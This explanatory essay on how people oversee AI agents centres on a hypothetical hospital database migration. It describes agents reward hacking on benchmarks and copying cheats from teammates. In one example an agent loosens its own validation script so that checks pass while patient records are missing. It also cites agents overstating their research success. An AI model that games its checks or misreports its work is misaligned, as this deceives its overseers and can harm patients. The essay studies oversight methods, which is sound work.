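The same model can behave differently in a new setting. In Thaman's benchmark, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. An overseer who has watched an agent complete 50 easy jobs honestly has therefore learned less than she might think about how it will behave on a hard one.

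Agents can also pick up cheating from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. An overseer who catches a cheat in a team of agents may therefore need to remove it from the agents' shared records as well as reject it.

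Telling an agent not to cheat helps, but the effect varies. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models on a set of hacking tasks. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% on average, but four models cheated more when told not to cheat. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the systems that ran the test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while referring to them in their reasoning.

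Most of these tests tempt agents to cheat, so the rates don't measure how often an agent would cheat in a hospital. The results do suggest that habits such as reading the log and checking what an agent did after a test failed should stay useful longer than the figures for particular models, which an overseer would have to keep relearning.

### The word "adjust" in step 3

Someone who knows about agents would see that the plan lets the agent edit the validation script that checks its own work. She would also know that a final message saying "all checks passed" doesn't prove the work is correct. A database administrator who has worked only with people might assume that the agent will change the script only to fix a bug.

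She still needs some knowledge of databases to judge what the agent changes. Suppose the hospital has 400,000 records and the script reports that every one of them differs, because the new database writes dates in another format. The agent would be right to make the script ignore the date format. But suppose the script reports that 300 records are missing, and the agent changes it to accept losses of up to 0.1%. That allows 400 missing records, so the check now passes even though 300 patients have no record. Each change might be a single line long, and after either one the agent could truthfully report that all checks had passed.

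An overseer who knows agents but not databases would know to read the diff, but she might not be able to tell these two changes apart. Before the agent starts, she could avoid some of the difficulty by letting it run the script but not edit it, so that a failed check always goes to a person.

How much this precaution matters depends on the model. Nobody has tested whether Gray Swan's rates apply to this migration, but if they did, one agent would almost never loosen the checks and another would do so more than half the time. Thaman's results suggest being especially careful when checks fail, because honest work becomes harder then.

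Knowing that agents exceed their tasks might even help with fault D. The hospital asked the agent to move its records, and nobody mentioned pausing the nightly exports. An overseer who looks for unrequested changes to other systems might ask who uses those exports and learn about the drug-interaction alerts. But careful administrators also pause jobs before a migration, so she would ask the same question about many harmless plans.

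## One supervisor with several kinds of knowledge, or a team

No one with only a single kind of knowledge would reliably catch all four faults in the hospital plan. The hospital could look for a dual expert, who has both domain and risk knowledge, or ask two specialists to read the plan. Two specialists are usually easier to find, but they can replace a dual expert only for some kinds of fault.

### Faults that take two facts to see

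Either an experienced administrator or a safety specialist, working alone, could notice fault B, the deletion of the old database before a restore test.

In fault D, the agent would pause the nightly exports, one of which feeds the wards' drug-interaction alerts. A pharmacist might know that the alerts depend on that export, and a specialist in software failures would know that a warning system cut off from its data can keep running without reporting an error. This is a joint fault, because only someone who puts the two facts together can see the danger. When the pharmacist reads "pause the nightly export jobs", she may assume that IT has made some arrangement for the alerts, while the specialist sees a sensible precaution.

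Catching fault C, the "adjusted" validation script, also takes two kinds of knowledge, but it is easier for a pair to catch than fault D. Someone who knows agents would know to ask an administrator about any change to the script, whereas in fault D neither person has an obvious reason to ask the other anything.

### What two readers catch together

For example, suppose a domain expert catches 50% of the faults that either reader could see, and a risk expert catches 40%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of these faults, so together they catch 70%, compared with 50% for the domain expert alone.

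For a pair to catch a joint fault, the domain expert has to mention the relevant fact and the risk expert has to see what it means. Suppose the domain expert has a 30% chance of mentioning it, because to her it is an ordinary detail of her work, and the risk expert, once told, sees the danger 80% of the time. The pair then catches 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of joint faults. A dual expert already knows the fact, so she could catch up to 80%, though somewhat less if it doesn't come to mind as she reads.

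Based on these figures, a team should probably focus on getting the domain expert to mention the fact more often. If the risk expert always saw what a fact meant, the pair would still catch only 30% of joint faults. If the domain expert mentioned the fact 90% of the time, the pair would catch 72%, nearly as many as the dual expert.

A second reader also adds false alarms. If each reader stops 5% of safe plans, and either can stop a plan alone, together they stop almost 10%. The hospital could require both to object to stop a plan, but then they would catch only 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the faults that either could see.

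#### When misses are not independent

The 70% figure assumes that a fault the domain expert misses is no harder than usual for the risk expert to catch. Often it will be harder, because some faults are subtle for everybody. But specialists with very different training may each be good at catching what the other misses, and then together they catch more than 70%. Throughout the table, the domain expert catches 50% of faults overall, the risk expert catches 40%, and each type of fault is equally common.

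| Situation | Domain expert catches | Risk expert catches | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both struggle with the same faults | 80% of obvious faults, 20% of subtle ones | 70% of obvious faults, 10% of subtle ones | 61% |
| Misses are independent | 50% of all faults | 40% of all faults | 70% |
| Each struggles with different faults | 80% of clinical faults, 20% of technical ones | 10% of clinical faults, 70% of technical ones | 79% |

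A hospital choosing a second reader should consider both how good she is overall and what she knows that the first reader doesn't.

Readers can also influence each other. If the risk expert knows that a respected colleague has already approved the plan, she may read it less carefully. Both may also believe the same reassuring summary from the agent. To keep their judgments independent, it would be sensible for them to read the plan separately and write down their objections before they talk. They still need to talk because some faults can be found only by combining what they know.

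### Sixteen flaws in a telephone bank

Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, measured what a second kind of knowledge adds when people look for usability problems, the things that make a system hard to use. He gave three groups the printed record of a customer trying to move $1,000 between two accounts by pressing keys on a telephone. The customer learns that they don't have access to this function only after entering both accounts, the amount and a confirmation.

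The record contained 16 design flaws. The novices were computer science students with no usability training. The regular specialists had a graduate degree or several years' work in usability, and the "double specialists" also had experience with this kind of telephone system. Everyone worked alone, and Nielsen then pooled the lists of randomly chosen people to see what a group would have found. The last column of the table shows what the same groups would have found if every flaw had been equally easy to spot.

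| Group | People | Flaws found by one person | Flaws found by several people | If all flaws were equally easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 31 | 22% | 51% (five people) | 71% |
| Regular specialists | 19 | 41% | 87% (five people) | 93% |
| Double specialists | 14 | 60% | 90% (three people) | 94% |

Every group fell short of the last column because some flaws were hard for nearly everyone in the group to find. The novices fell furthest short. For example, none of the 31 noticed that the system used both "enter" and "press" for the same action, so adding a few more novices would probably not have helped.

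Five flaws account for about two-thirds of the gap between the regular and double specialists, and all five involved using a telephone instead of a screen. The largest difference was over the opening menu, which began "Enter one for account information". A caller hears the number before learning what it is for, and has to remember it while listening. Only 11% of the regular specialists noticed this, compared with 71% of the double specialists. The same order does no harm on a screen. This is a joint fault, because seeing it requires combining a principle of usability (don't burden the user's memory) with a fact about telephones (a caller can't look back at the menu).

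Nielsen's results for individual flaws imply that two regular specialists would together find about 61% of the flaws, roughly as many as one double specialist. But matching one double specialist's chance of noticing the menu would take about 11 regular specialists. Adding people with the same knowledge therefore works well for finding ordinary flaws but is very inefficient for joint ones.

Even the double specialists did badly at noticing that something was missing. Only 21% objected that the final error message didn't tell the customer how to solve the problem. Across three systems that Nielsen studied on paper, a single evaluator found 33% of these flaws and about half of the others. Evaluators of three working systems showed no such weakness, probably because people who use a system get stuck when something is missing, while people who read about it can keep reading. An overseer reading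 a written plan is in the same position.

The study included nobody who knew telephone systems but not usability, so we can't tell whether a telephone engineer and a usability specialist could have matched a double specialist by talking to each other. That comparison would matter most to the hospital. We also can't learn much from the study about false alarms, because Nielsen compiled the list of flaws partly from the evaluators' reports and had missed six of the 16 himself until he read them.

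### Course designers and clinicians

A newer study, *Learning Designers as Expert Evaluators of Usability* (Adams, Miller-Lewis and Tieman, 2023), looked at specialists who each had one kind of knowledge. They commented on a prototype website for people looking after a dying relative at home. Seven learning designers, who build online courses at universities, reported an average of 28.9 errors, and four palliative care professionals reported an average of 19.3. Six family carers averaged 9.0, but they were doing timed tasks on an earlier version of the site, so their figure isn't really comparable.

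The designers led because they reported more problems with how the site worked. The two expert groups reported almost the same number of content errors, 11.0 per designer and 10.8 per clinician. But the designers offered 21 passages of replacement text and the clinicians only one, while the clinicians were good at correcting statements about palliative care. Spelling and grammar was the only type of error that designers, clinicians and carers all reported.

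This looks like the last row of the invented table, in which each specialist catches what the other misses, though chance may explain part of it. Adams and colleagues say their study was too small to detect most differences reliably, and when a website has well over a hundred errors, small groups may happen to report different ones. They also counted reported errors without checking them against an independent list of real ones, so a reviewer could score highly by reporting harmless things. Dual experts might do that too. Adams and colleagues cite earlier research in which dual experts reported many problems that didn't trouble real users.

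Both of these studies pooled notes from people who had worked alone. Working together could help people find joint faults, but it could also make them worse at noticing ordinary ones. Klein (2006), in *The Strengths and Limitations of Teams for Detecting Problems*, concludes that teams are not necessarily better than individuals at detecting problems. Klein argues that a team can attend to more signs of trouble than any of its members and look at them from more points of view, but it can also become less alert, overlook early signs and get confused when trying to make sense of them.

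### An engineer in the control room

American nuclear plants have tried both arrangements for decades. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded from its studies that the people on shift needed to get better at recognising and diagnosing abnormal events. It therefore required every plant to have a shift technical advisor on duty by 1 January 1980, with a degree or the equivalent in science or engineering and training in how the plant behaves in accidents (Doane, 2021, *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design*).

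The advisor's job was to help the shift supervisor understand what was happening, and the NRC's guidance barred advisors from working the controls or commanding the crew. The NRC meant the post to last only until supervisors were better qualified and control rooms better designed.

The operators knew the plant, and the advisor knew what an unusual combination of readings might mean. As in the calculation for joint faults, this could work only if the operators told the advisor what they had seen. According to the NRC's *The Role of Shift Technical Advisors and Importance of Reporting Operational Events* (1981), crews were not routinely consulting advisors when they identified potential safety problems. Many plants had also failed to define the advisor's duties.

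Ten years later, the arrangement still had problems. In *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader*, a letter to the owner of the Vermont Yankee plant, Partlow (1992) enclosed the findings of an NRC staff survey from May 1991. Of 79 reactors with a separate advisor, 20 kept the advisor on call, generally with ten minutes to reach the control room. Some were on call for 24 hours and had somewhere to sleep inside the plant. Many advisors trained separately from the crews they advised, and at several plants the staff seemed to lack confidence in them. An advisor who arrives ten minutes into an emergency has to rely on people who barely know her to tell her what she missed.

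Crews also gave their advisors other jobs. One night in June 1991, lightning started a fire at the Yankee-Rowe plant and cut off its outside power and normal telephones. Once the reactor was stable, the short-handed supervisor sent the advisor to another room to report to the plant manager on an emergency telephone. Vermont Yankee wanted its advisor to lead the fire brigade. NRC staff objected that a fire might cause the kind of event the advisor was there to assess, but they let the practice continue while they reviewed their policy.

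#### Why one person could hold both posts

Since 1985, the NRC had allowed plants to combine the advisor's post with that of a senior reactor operator if the person had the necessary engineering or science qualifications. It preferred this option because an operator who was also an engineer would know the plant thoroughly, would train and work with the crew, and might have more credibility with them. In 1991, 32 reactors relied entirely on people in this dual role.

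Making the operator and the engineer the same person solved the problem of getting one to tell the other something. But if an operator stopped to act as advisor during an emergency, the rest of the crew could have too few people to read procedures and work the controls. Partlow's enclosure also reports that people in the dual role could find it difficult to direct the emergency response while keeping an independent view of the "big picture".

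The 80% detection rate for a dual expert therefore depends on her having time to think. An overseer who has to approve an agent's actions one by one, answer questions from the wards and watch for wider dangers could know everything necessary and still miss fault D. An assistant with no special expertise might help her more than further training.

None of these documents includes a count of the problems advisors caught, so we can't tell how much either arrangement improved safety. The NRC's commissioners said in 1989 that the advisor had been "a worthwhile addition", and in 2021 every operating power reactor in the United States still had one, either in a separate post or in one combined with another role.

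The supposedly temporary post of advisor became dispensable only when the work changed. Doane reports that NRC staff agreed to let a new design of small reactor, NuScale, operate without one. At older plants, the advisor often has to work out from several instruments whether the most important safety functions are still intact, while NuScale's displays show this continuously. In the accidents covered by its safety analysis, the reactor also stays safe for at least 72 hours without human action, so the crew has time to call an expert. A hospital might get a similar benefit by making an agent's actions reversible. If the paused exports could restart within a minute and nobody was prescribing medicine at the time, staff could call the pharmacist at home.

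### What lets two specialists work as one

When no dual expert is available, the aim is to make the pharmacist much more likely to mention the export. Sociologists have studied a similar problem in what they call trading zones, where groups need to cooperate but have trouble understanding each other's language. In *Trading Zones Revisited*, Collins, Evans and Michael Gorman describe several forms of cooperation, which differ in how much the groups have to understand about each other.

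The least demanding way for two groups with different expertise to work together is for one to order a deliverable, which it can specify in advance and the other can supply without knowing what it is for. For example, gravitational-wave physicists can order a seismometer of a certain sensitivity at a certain spot. The installer doesn't need to know that the physicists will use it to reject data spoiled by ground vibrations.

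Contracting for deliverables works badly when nobody can specify everything in advance. Collins and Evans's group hired a software firm to write the program for their Imitation Games. They expected the firm to adapt the program as its staff came to understand the research, but the firm did only what the group had formally specified and charged extra for anything else. The group eventually employed its own programmer, who became part of the research team.

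A hospital could easily make the same mistake with its pharmacist. Suppose the database administrator emails her to ask whether the plan covers all the prescription records. She checks and correctly answers yes, but nobody mentions the alerts. The administrator couldn't have known to ask about them unless he already suspected the fault.

Another way is to send an ambassador. A member of one group spends enough time with the other to acquire interactional expertise, or fluency in its language, and can then represent its thinking to their own group. Before gravitational-wave physicists had detected anything, they needed astronomers to point telescopes towards possible signals. When the physicists discussed how many possible signals to report, one of them, acting as an ambassador, could write that the astronomers would rather receive more alerts than fewer.

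An administrator who had spent a few months working closely with the pharmacy might do something similar. She might not know what each export does, but she would know that pharmacists worry about interrupted data, so she would ask them about the pause. If this raised the chance of the fact coming up from 30% to 70%, the pair would catch 56% of joint faults instead of 24%. Only one of the two has to learn the other's terms and concerns, and she can do that without qualifying as a pharmacist.

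This becomes harder as the team grows. Collins, Evans and Gorman are pessimistic about multidisciplinary projects in which many specialists each contribute a piece and nobody understands how the pieces fit together. They think such a project needs a manager with at least interactional expertise in every field involved, and that projects usually start without one. They rely on argument and experience, and don't measure how often such projects fail. If they are right, a hospital that adds a laboratory scientist, a security engineer and an AI tester to its review panel still needs a chair with several kinds of knowledge.

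### Domain experts or oversight specialists

A hospital choosing an overseer may have to pick between the two usual candidates, domain experts and specialists in AI failures. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* found that domain experts want some of what the specialists know. In its workshops, small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

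The participants said it would have helped to know more about the system's abilities and how it reached its decisions, and to exchange ideas with other overseers. Some had preferred to look for unfairly awarded marks using what they knew of the system's strengths and weaknesses. The workshops didn't measure how many errors anyone caught, so we don't know whether these methods worked better.

An oversight specialist can apply much of her knowledge in any department. She would ask to see the agent's log in a laboratory just as she would in a pharmacy. But she depends on other people for nearly every fact about the work. If ten departments share her, they might call her only after something has gone wrong, as happened with the on-call advisors in nuclear plants.

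If a hospital can have only one overseer, it should probably choose someone who knows the work and its hazards, then brief her on the agent. Telling her that the model sometimes loosens its own checks is much easier than teaching an outsider all the undocumented ways the hospital's systems depend on each other. The argument is weaker for organisations that do simple work, because there is less local knowledge to learn, and for those that change agents every month, because there is more to keep up with about the agents.

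The choice also depends on the plan. The table gives the suggested minimum mix of knowledge for different types of plan, assuming the overseers have enough time and the authority to stop the agent. These are judgements based on the evidence above, because nobody has tested these combinations on agents' plans.

| Type of plan | Example | Least mix of knowledge | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
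| Easy to undo, and mistakes show at once | Changing the opening hours on the hospital's website | Domain knowledge | One practitioner |
| Familiar work with an irreversible step | Deleting the old database (fault B) | Domain knowledge and knowledge of that work's hazards | One experienced practitioner, or a practitioner and a safety specialist who read the plan separately |
| The agent can change the checks on its own work | Adjusting the validation script (fault C) | Domain knowledge and knowledge of the agent | One person with both, or an agent specialist who asks a practitioner about each change |
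| Uses material from another field | Merging laboratory results (fault A) | Knowledge of both fields, including how errors in the material cause harm | A practitioner from each field |
| Changes something that other departments rely on | Pausing the nightly exports (fault D) | Risk knowledge and local knowledge of who depends on what | A dual expert who knows the hospital, or two specialists who talk before approving the plan |
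| Could cause harm before anyone can be consulted | Switching every ward to the new system during a busy shift | Domain knowledge, risk knowledge and knowledge of the agent, all available on the spot | A dual expert briefed on the agent, with a colleague to handle everything else |

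## Judging work one could not do, with help from tools

An overseer who knows a field well may still know less about it than the agent she supervises. AI agents now do many tasks better than most specialists, so having a specialist check their work can seem like having a good club player check a chess computer's moves.

Suppose a plan depends on the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. The agent gets 95 right, the overseer would get 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on about 23 questions, and the agent would be right about 19 of them. If the overseer always imposed her own answer, she would make the plan worse. But if she could tell which four of her objections were correct, together they would get 99 right.

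An overseer therefore doesn't have to be better than the agent, but she has to know when to overrule it. Perhaps she can do this without much expertise in the field, by judging the agent instead of its work or by having other AI models examine the work for her.

### Judging the expert instead of the work

Patients choose surgeons without being able to operate. Collins and Evans call the ability to judge experts or their work meta-expertise, and describe several kinds besides referred expertise. According to *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, an outline of their theory, some kinds require only understanding people, while others require understanding the subject.

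Everyone learns one of the first kind by growing up in a society. We use it to choose between politicians or salespeople, by noticing whether they seem evasive and whether their stories are consistent. Demeanour is almost useless for judging an agent, because a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Consistency is more useful. An overseer with no database skills can notice that the agent reported deleting five files when the log lists six. She can also give the same job to a second agent and ask about any differences between the two plans. But both checks can fail. The hospital plan is perfectly consistent, and two copies of one model may well make the same mistake.

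People also judge experts they know personally. A nurse may learn that one surgeon always underestimates how long an operation will take. An overseer can get to know an agent this way, but may have to start again when the supplier changes the model.

Technical connoisseurship requires more knowledge of the subject. An architect who has never laid a tile can recommend a tiler because she has seen many floors and talked with many people about what makes a good one. This ability depends on interactional expertise, so an overseer would need years among practitioners to acquire it. It also works best when the quality of the work is visible, as it is with tiling. A database that mixes laboratory units looks fine until somebody reads the affected column.

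The last kind is downward discrimination, in which someone judges people who know no more than she does, as in peer review. An overseer can judge even an agent that outperforms her this way, because the agent can know far more than the hospital's pharmacist about databases and far less about what the nightly exports feed. She is judging downward when she reads the first line of the plan. Of the 23 disagreements, she should insist on the ones about her own hospital and usually defer to the agent on the rest.

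People who can't judge experts directly often rely on credentials, a track record or experience. The outline calls experience the best of these, though no guarantee of competence. An agent's benchmark score is roughly its credential. Its track record may consist of migrations that finished on time, but an overseer can learn little from that about harm that appeared later in another department. A model may also have trained on many accounts of migrations and still have no experience of this hospital.

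### Two models arguing in front of a judge

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform us. Researchers often test solutions with an experimental design called sandwiching, so named because the model ranks between two groups of people in ability. Non-experts use the model to do a task that they couldn't do reliably alone. Experts take part only at the end, when they supply the right answers. If the non-experts did badly, the researchers change the method and try again.

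In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this test, in which non-experts answered two sets of hard questions just by chatting with a model to draw out what it knew. This worked imperfectly but surprisingly well, even though models then were much weaker than today's.

A more recent design is closer to reviewing plans. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert describes a program they want, and a model writes a document setting out what it should do. The researchers assess how close non-expert supervision comes to what an expert could achieve. They judge the document instead of the finished program because reviewing a large program takes a lot of expertise, and coding mistakes would make it hard to tell whether the model had understood the user.

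Another method is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope that someone who couldn't find a mistake herself will recognise it once the opposing model has pointed it out. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single consultant, using claims about COVID-19. Some judges started with mainstream views and others were sceptical. Judges were more accurate after a debate, when the correlation between their final judgements and the truth was 0.41, than after hearing a consultant, when it was 0.20. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect.) Judges often became surer of a belief when the consultant agreed with it, whether or not it was true, and often resisted when the consultant disagreed.

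*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found that debate made people more accurate and corrected far more beliefs than it wrongly reversed. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. The same could happen at the hospital, because an overseer who asks the agent to explain its own plan hears only one consultant. She would probably do better to have a second model argue that the plan is unsafe.

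Having an AI model judge the debate too would be cheaper, but this worked less reliably. Some of the weaker models became more accurate after debates, while others became less accurate. Panels of AI judges didn't help overall, and when a panel's members were all alike, wrong positions were at least as persuasive as right ones.

Debate also can't bring out a fact that neither model has, however persuasive the models are. If both lack the information that a nightly export feeds the drug-interaction alerts, the judge won't hear about the export, even if the models argue well about other issues.

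Many methods of scalable oversight split a hard question into easier ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that these methods usually assume one person can judge each part correctly, though experts may disagree about some parts. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. But people can become overconfident if they treat the parts as independent when the same error could affect several.

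A plan can also be dangerous because of how its steps combine. If the hospital gave each step to a different reader, one would approve backing up and deleting the old database, and another would approve testing a restore. Both might miss that the restore should be tested before the database is deleted.

Companies have little practical experience with these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

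### Automated judges of agents' behaviour

A hospital could also have a model read every plan or log and flag the dangerous ones. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this by comparing new cases with old ones. A language model first summarises each record of an agent's behaviour by setting, type of risk and what the agent did. The system then picks representative cases, aiming for about a tenth of the collection. The model receives the correct label for each of these, "safe" or "unsafe", and explains it in writing. When a new case arrives, the system finds the most similar old cases and gives them to the model as a guide, along with their explanations.

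Luo and colleagues also built a collection of 2,293 records, labelled by people as safe or unsafe, for testing such judges. They report that their system improved every model they tried and that the best models matched human experts. The system's accuracy reached 96.1% on an older test called R-Judge.

This is a strong result, and a hospital could reasonably use such a system as an extra reader. But accuracy doesn't show how the errors divide between missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose the system was equally accurate on safe and unsafe plans and did as well in the hospital as on R-Judge. Among 1,000 plans, 10 of them unsafe, it would catch nearly all 10 and raise about 39 false alarms. About one alarm in five would be justified, compared with one in nine for the first overseer described earlier. Someone who knows the work would still have to tell the real dangers from the false alarms.

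The system also depends on people having already labelled similar cases. If nobody has labelled a plan that paused a hospital's exports, the nearest old case might be a harmless pause on a shopping website. The four faults in the hospital plan also contain nothing that looks malicious. Luo and colleagues say this is usually true of accidents, which makes them harder than attacks for automated judges to identify.

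*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) gives another reason to keep experts involved. An advanced model without calibration agreed with the experts' consensus far less than a judge with the experts' reasoning built into it, and repeatedly rewriting the uncalibrated model's instructions didn't close the gap. Agreement between automated judges is weak evidence that they are right, because two models can agree that an answer is balanced when no specialist would think so.

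### Plans that look right

Even a person who understands a task can trust a bad plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied whether people could take part in the planning, the execution or both.

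Taking part could help people repair imperfect plans and correct mistakes during execution, but it didn't teach them when to trust the agent. He et al. suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Taking part was also mentally demanding, made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse.

These tasks require no specialist training, so a lack of expertise can't easily explain the misplaced trust. A plan laid out in tidy steps may look more reliable than it is. A specialist would have more knowledge to test it against, but that knowledge would help only if she stopped to use it.

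#### Ten developers describe their habits

In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review plans from coding agents. Six said they skimmed plans, limited their time on them or went straight past them. One would read at most a page before accepting a plan. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result.

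Reviewing a plan quickly can be sensible if the overseer then checks the result closely. One overseer spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. This habit is a bad one for the hospital plan, because the agent deletes the old database before anyone can inspect the result.

Careful reading would not have solved every problem. One practitioner had received a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's documentation. Another said some restrictions existed only "in someone's head". Fault D is of this kind, and neither a more capable agent nor a more patient reader could find it in the plan's text.

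#### A plan that lists its assumptions

Felder and colleagues built a tool called Waypoint to make an agent's plans easier to question. The agent has to state which sources it examined and which it couldn't reach. It also lists its important assumptions, marks whether each has evidence, and gives the alternatives it rejected. Each phase of the plan ends with checks, some for the agent to run and others for a person to judge. Technical detail is hidden until the reader opens it. The reader can comment on any line, reject an assumption or add a check.

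In the hospital plan, step 1 might come with the note "Assumption: no clinical system depends on the nightly exports. Evidence: none." Someone who knew nothing about pharmacy could see that this assumption needed checking and call the people who might know. But the agent can list only the assumptions it notices. Waypoint makes the agent reread its draft for unstated ones, which should help, though an agent that never considered who uses the exports might still leave this one out.

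Sixteen developers then each planned two features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it, including the time the agent spent on revisions. The developers also asked for different things with Waypoint than without it.

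| What the developers' comments and requests concerned | With Waypoint | Ordinary planning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, checks or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| What the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| How to build it | 6 | 7 |
| How the plan was presented | 7 | 12 |
| Managing the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |

Reviewers who ask for more evidence and fewer layout changes are probably using their attention better, but the trial didn't measure whether they detected more faults. Nobody planted faults in the plans, and Felder and colleagues didn't count how many dangerous steps the developers missed. Agents later carried out all 32 plans, and every resulting program passed the functional tests. But 16 programs that agents wrote without any plan also passed, so these tests couldn't have revealed a benefit from reviewing.

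With Waypoint, the developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes, rating their willingness 3.88 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.38. But they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan, and they didn't rate the plans as significantly more correct. Their extra confidence may have been justified, since they had seen more of the agent's assumptions and asked for more checks, or it may have been the misplaced trust that He and colleagues describe. To find out, researchers would have to mix faulty plans with sound ones and see whether willingness rose only for the sound ones.

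Felder and colleagues checked whether agents followed the requests that developers had added to the plans. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans. Six of the seven failures in the ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in small steps. An overseer who adds a safeguard to a plan should therefore make sure that the agent carries it out.

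All 16 developers could already read code, although 14 had no more than five years' professional experience. Waypoint may help people like them use what they know, but the trial doesn't show that it would help someone who couldn't program at all.

### Do experts still find what models miss?

The case for demanding expertise is stronger if specialists regularly catch errors that the best models overlook. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has looked for such errors in its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 the group gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Its staff graded the results against the standard they expect of a colleague.

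The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that staff would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities.

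Newer models also fell short of the employee standard on real Epoch tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met it, not even the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A high score on general tests therefore does not guarantee that a model's work can go unchecked.

Agents' reports of their own success can also be unreliable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The models' best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

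This is good evidence that experts can still find faults in the best models' work, but weaker evidence that only experts can, because Epoch's staff were judging their own kind of work and nobody gave the same outputs to less expert people with tools. Someone who had never run such an experiment might have asked why so many answers were blank, but would have found it harder to judge whether the explanation was reasonable. The grades also measured quality rather than danger, and a report that isn't good enough to publish may still be safe.

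The range of tasks that people do better than agents is also shrinking. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If a hospital justifies its overseer's job only by her ability to outperform an agent, that justification might soon no longer hold for some tasks.

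### What the tools replace and what they rely on

Tools are most likely to replace knowledge that is general and written down. A second model that checked for dangers in merging laboratory results would probably flag units, because textbooks cover them. It would probably also flag deleting a database before testing the backup. The overseer could then learn of faults A and B without being a laboratory scientist or a database administrator. Nobody has tested this with plans like the hospital's, but it is a realistic use of today's models.

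She would still need to find out whether the two laboratories use different units and judge whether the agent's revised plan converts them correctly. A tool can prompt her to ask about the units, but a laboratory manager may be the only person who knows the answer. For fault D, the tool may not even prompt her to ask. Knowledge of one workplace is therefore harder to replace with a tool than knowledge of a profession.

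Fault C is somewhere in between. A tool could show the overseer each change to the validation script and explain it in plain language. If the explanation was "The script now tolerates small differences", she would still need to know that one of those differences might be 300 missing patients. A model could point that out too, but then she would be trusting one model's account of another's work.

Overseers must decide for themselves which account to trust, and people often do this badly. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Presumably they accepted some wrong answers and overruled some right ones. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) explains that a combination can do better only if people and AI make different errors and there is a way to exploit the difference.

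She needs a way to judge a plan independently of the agent, so that her errors differ from the agent's. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, argue that effective assessment requires judgement at least partly independent of the system. An overseer who learned everything she knows about databases from the agent would tend to miss the same problems it does. It would help her to write down what she expects a safe migration to include before she opens the plan or asks another model about it.

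A better interface can't give an overseer everything she needs. Faas and colleagues spent three months with eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. A new filter helped the tutors choose which conversations to examine, but they remained unsure whether their corrections made any difference. Faas and colleagues attribute this uncertainty to the lack of feedback about what happened after a correction, which redesigning the screen could not provide.

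Tools may let a few experts support many overseers. One experienced database administrator could label 200 old plans for an automated judge that people in ten departments could then use. They would need to know less about databases than she does, as long as she was available for the alarms they couldn't resolve. But each new database system or model could introduce faults that her 200 examples don't cover, and somebody who knows the work would have to recognise those faults and add examples of them.

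## How automation wears expertise away

A database administrator who can label 200 plans as safe or dangerous learned this by moving databases herself, which agents now do. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate. The operator has to do the rest, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

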